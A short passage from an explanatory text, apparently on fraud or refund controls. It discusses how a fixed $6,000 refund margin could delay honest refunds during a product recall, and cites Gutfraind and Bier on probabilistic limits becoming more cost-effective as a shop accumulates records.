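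Margins can also delay honest refunds. On the day of a product recall, honest customers would quickly use up the $6,000, and the rest would have to wait. Gutfraind and Bier accept that probabilistic methods may become more cost-effective as data accumulate. With a year of records, the shop could set a limit that honest refunds would exceed only once or twice a year, but a new shop would have to guess.
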